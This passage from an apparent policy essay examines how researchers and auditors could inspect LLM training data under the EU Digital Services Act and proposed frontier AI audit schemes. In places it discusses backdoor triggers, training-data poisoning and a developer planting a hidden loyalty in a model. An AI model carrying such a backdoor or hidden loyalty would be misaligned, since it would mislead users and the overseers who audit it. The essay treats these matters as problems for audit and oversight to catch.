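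On 31 August 2026, the European Commission announced that ChatGPT counts as a very large online search engine under the Digital Services Act (*Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply. Developers whose own services are below the 45 million user threshold remain outside these rules.

ChatGPT's DSA designation may not cover its chat function, the part that matters to an auditor of training data. In *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform*, Stan (2026) argues that the designation covers only the part that retrieves web pages. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) read it more broadly in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, because the decision does not appear to separate the two functions and OpenAI must also assess risks from "related systems", which could include the chat function.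 They also argue that training data is relevant to the risks the law covers, because it affects the quality and reliability of the information ChatGPT gives to millions of people.

The rules do not settle whether researchers can request training data. The European Commission's examples of data they can request include users' profiles, recommendations, advertising prices and content moderation records. Training data is not among the examples, but the Commission says that the kinds of data may change. Annabell (2026) points out in *Regulating a floating signifier* that neither the DSA nor the delegated regulation defines "data", and argues that companies take advantage of this to offer only aggregated, predefined datasets. OpenAI would probably contest a request for its whole pretraining corpus.

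A narrower request would be more likely to succeed. Researchers could ask how many documents in each language came from the 1,183 state media addresses that *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* compiled, and how often the model trained on them. These counts would contain no personal data and little of value to a rival. They would miss official wording that other sites had copied, but they would give auditors a figure that no large company has published.

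Even a successful request could take most of a year, and OpenAI might have released a new model by then. A researcher who applied in early January 2027 might not get a decision until late April, because 80 working days is 16 weeks. Mediating a dispute could add as many as 65 working days, plus the time the regulator took to consider the company's objections.

The conditions would also limit which harms researchers could report. A newspaper that wanted to know whether OpenAI had copied its articles would have a commercial interest, so it could not apply. A university team could study how much news the model trained on, but authors would probably need a different route to find out about a particular book. If someone found a backdoor, publishing the trigger before OpenAI had fixed the model would help attackers. Goanta and Iamnitchi warn that peer-reviewed publication may not suit the most sensitive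 data, partly because reviewers could not see it.

### Secure rooms and go-betweens

The DSA's rules for secure systems address several complaints that news publishers made about their inspection of OpenAI's data. The publishers say OpenAI refused to install some of their software, and the European Commission says companies should not restrict the analytical tools that researchers use. The operator of a secure system has to provide enough computing power and log who uses the system. The operator can be a third party, so the audited company need not control the machines.

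For a large model, this looks technically feasible, since a university computing centre could store a 70-terabyte index. The developer would have to trust the centre's security, and the researchers would have to trust that the copy was complete. A hash of the dataset, published with the model, would help them check the copy.

Hausenloy and colleagues propose making this kind of disclosure mandatory. Above a certain threshold, developers and the companies that sell them data would have to disclose pretraining and fine-tuning datasets to a third-party evaluator. An evaluator who received data from several developers could also test Open Future's claim without publishing any company's list.

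### Private auditors and levels of assurance

Financial auditors already read companies' confidential records and publish only their conclusions. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose a similar system for the most advanced AI developers, with four *AI Assurance Levels* that describe how much confidence an audit justifies:

| Level | What it offers | Status |
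|---|---|---|
| 1 | Conclusions mainly about a particular system, with heavy reliance on what the company says | The best current practice; recommended as a baseline |
| 2 | More access to non-public information, less reliance on the company's statements and a broader look at the company | Recommended soon for the leading developers |
| 3 | Fewer assumptions taken for granted and a wider range of systems and processes examined | Not yet feasible |
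| 4 | Enough evidence to rule out significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

At the lower levels, an auditor might review the company's records of its training data sources and partly trust that they are complete. Ruling out deception would require something like the training records that Choi, Liu and others have designed.

Companies currently negotiate individual contracts with outside evaluators and can strongly influence the timing, scope and publication of the results. Brundage and colleagues want standard terms that stop companies from shopping for favourable auditors, disclosure of financial ties, and waiting periods for people who move between auditing and industry. They also propose a body that would supervise auditors and could withdraw their accreditation, modelled on the US board that oversees the accountants of listed companies.

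These safeguards matter because an auditor who depends on a company's fees has a reason not to upset it. Brundage and colleagues call for urgent work on other ways to pay auditors, but for now companies usually hire their own. The public would read a summary or a redacted report, while the company's board and, in some cases, regulators would get the full version.

Private audits could work well for poisoning that is accidental or done by outsiders, because the company also wants to find it and can fix the model before anyone publishes the details. They would be much less reliable if the company itself had planted a hidden loyalty, at least until the highest assurance level becomes feasible. State influence is less clearly covered, because the proposal addresses harm from models that behave in unintended ways, and an auditor would have to decide that a pro-government slant counts as such harm.

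The proposal's four categories of risk are misuse, unintended behaviour, information security, and social effects such as addiction to AI. Copyright is not among them, so a company could pass such an audit after training its model on pirated novels.
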